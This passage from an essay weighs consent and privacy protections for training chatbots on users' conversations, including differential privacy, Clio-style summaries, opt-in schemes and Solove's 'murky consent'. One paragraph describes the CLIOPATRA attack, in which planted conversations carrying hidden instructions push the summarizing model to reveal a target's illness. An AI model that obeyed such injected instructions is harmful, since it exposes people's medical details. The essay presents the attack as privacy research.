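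Deduplication also offers no guarantee. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) point out that newer attacks increasingly get around such measures, and propose combining models when the chatbot writes its answer. In a simplified version, a provider trains two models on separate halves of the conversations. If Joan's letter is in one half, the model trained on it may give "Hartley" a high probability after "Denis", but nothing in the other model's training data would make it do the same. The service gives a word a high probability only if both models do.

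In an example from Segal and colleagues, one model gives a memorized word a probability of 91 percent and the other gives it 10 percent. An earlier way of combining the two models still gives the word 53 percent. Comparing the relative probabilities that each model gives to the words lowers this to 15 percent. Their full method also keeps the probabilities of most words close to the original model's, and they found no loss of quality. The protection fails if both models were trained on the private detail, so a provider would need to put all of one person's conversations in the same half of the training data. The provider also could not publish the separate models, and running more than one model for every answer costs more.

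### Learning from summaries

Providers can learn some things from conversations without training on them. *Clio* (2024) describes a system at Anthropic in which a language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, drops small groups, and has another model describe each remaining group. With such a system, a company could find that many people misread the same phrase in genetic reports, then pay experts to write better explanations and train on those.

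Clio's protections depend on the models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a copy of the system, with invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and submits conversations that resemble the person's own and contain hidden instructions to reveal the illness. If the system drops groups of fewer than 50, the attacker submits 49, so the group is kept only if the target's conversation joins it. The attack recovered the person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, and was almost never wrong when it named an illness.

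Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack would be, because it would become harder in a larger pool of conversations and the attacker needs to see the summaries. In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers study Claude conversations through the system, and published summaries from it. An outside audit could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider someone who both plants conversations and reads the results. One of them works at Google, which has developed a rival method, but their criticism does not depend on that method being better.

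*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes Google's alternative. It groups conversations with differential privacy, counts the keywords in each group, and adds noise to the counts so that only words common to many conversations remain. A language model then writes a summary from the keywords alone. The model has no access to the conversations, so instructions hidden in them cannot make it reveal their contents. An attack that tried to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, against 0.58 for a simplified imitation of Clio. Stronger privacy settings produced fewer and less precise groups. The privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for frequent users. At a conference in June 2026, Google still presented the method as a framework under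 evaluation (Pravilov, 2026, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*).

### Whether protection replaces permission

A provider that protects each user with a small epsilon could argue that training affects Joan too little to wrong her, so training does not require her consent. This argument is fairly strong for the trained model, but differential privacy does not stop a contractor from reading her letter, delete the copy on the provider's servers or block a court order for it. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from posting users' images, because the agents had the images themselves.

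Strong protection makes consent easier to obtain. It lowers the stakes, which matters on the fair-transaction account, and a provider with a tested limit could describe the risk much more precisely. But Faden and Beauchamp would still ask whether Joan had authorized the use.

Differential privacy also weakens the case for training without asking. If the model comes out almost the same with or without one user's conversations, the provider loses almost nothing when that user refuses. If millions refused, the provider would have to accept either a worse model or weaker privacy. That is a reason to persuade people to take part, but not to treat those who have never heard of the setting as having agreed.

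### Changing how providers ask

King and colleagues would make every provider ask first, at the cost of a smaller and probably less representative set of conversations.

Many people might agree to let researchers use their chatbot conversations. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, asked 157 Americans to judge invitations to imaginary studies in which they would talk to a chatbot. The invitations varied in seven features, such as the topic, how long the researchers would keep the data and whether they would use it to train the model. Each person judged 12 of the 864 possible designs and, on average, agreed to take part in 61 percent of those they judged.

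People were more willing to take part when the model would train on their data to personalize its answers than when it would not train on their data. Training for general accuracy made no clear difference to willingness, though people rated it more appropriate than no training. Anonymity mattered most by far. People were less willing when nobody would tell or ask them about later uses of their data, but on average it made no detectable difference whether the researchers promised to inform them, let them opt out or ask them to opt in.

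Providers could cite this study in support of opt-out, but the invitations presented training as a benefit and did not mention that a model might retain what people typed. They also promised some participants that nobody could trace a conversation back to them, which no filter can guarantee. On average, both schemes also came with a promise to notify people, which Joan never noticed receiving. When the data would improve the model's accuracy, people felt safest with opt-in for studies of medical advice and with opt-out for studies of film recommendations.

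Providers could also pay for conversations or ask people to donate them. Donors can reread their conversations and choose which ones to share, which makes their consent more specific than any account setting does. But payment would attract people who need the money, and some would invent conversations to earn it. It would also give users a reason to share more about other people, who would gain nothing from it. Donors would probably leave out their most embarrassing questions, which may be the most important ones for a chatbot to answer well.

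Christakis proposes a separate Sealed Mode for health and similar subjects. The provider would not train on these conversations, use them for advertising or pick them at random for human review. It would also delete them quickly. With permission, the chatbot could remember the user's conditions and medicines in a profile that stayed inside the mode. Existing temporary chats have no such profile because they are meant to leave no history. Technical barriers would back up the provider's promises where possible. Apple and Meta already run some AI features on hardware designed to prevent the companies from reading the data.

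People could misuse such a mode to hide abuse, as Christakis recognises. To limit this, the study proposes that the chatbot refuse other subjects in the mode, keep a few automatic checks for serious danger, and record each time staff gain access. Outside certification could help users trust the mode. A bigger difficulty is that Joan would have to notice the mode and choose it. The mode might also lead people to think that their other conversations were safe to train on, including the one about heart-friendly dinners. A provider could reduce both problems by offering to move a conversation into the mode when it turns to health, although it would miss some of these conversations.

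Asking about every conversation would give people the most control, but they would soon stop reading the question, as they have with cookie banners. A provider could instead ask only when it has selected a conversation for training. Most users would then seldom see a request, and Joan would see the letter next to the question, probably for the first time since she pasted it. The provider would have to keep the conversation linked to her account until she answered, and treat silence as a refusal.

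### Partial consent and duties

In *Murky Consent*, Daniel Solove argues that almost nobody fully consents to what companies do with their data, and that better notices will not change this. He proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as partial, between a real yes and no agreement at all, rather than ignore people's choices. Such consent would give a company only limited and insecure permission to use the data. In return, the company would have a duty to seek consent fairly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk.

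If the law took this approach, Joan's click might allow her provider to keep her chat and use it to fix faults, but it probably wouldn't allow the provider to train on the clinic's letter, because she had no reason to expect that use. The duty to avoid unreasonable risk could require the provider to test how much its models memorize and to limit how much they learn from each user. The duty could also protect Denis if the law extended it to people whom users mention.

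Duties on companies would leave users with much less to do, but they would not be enough on their own. A novelist might object to improving a product that competes with her, and another user might dislike the company. Neither objection is about leaks, so no safeguard would resolve it. If regulators allowed well-protected training and removed the choice, they would be deciding for these people which objections are reasonable.

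Solove's proposal avoids this because it keeps consent, however imperfect, alongside the duties. European law similarly pairs the two for companies that rely on legitimate interests. But the right to refuse is of little use to someone who does not know she has it. A duty to seek consent fairly would therefore require putting the question where Joan would see it.
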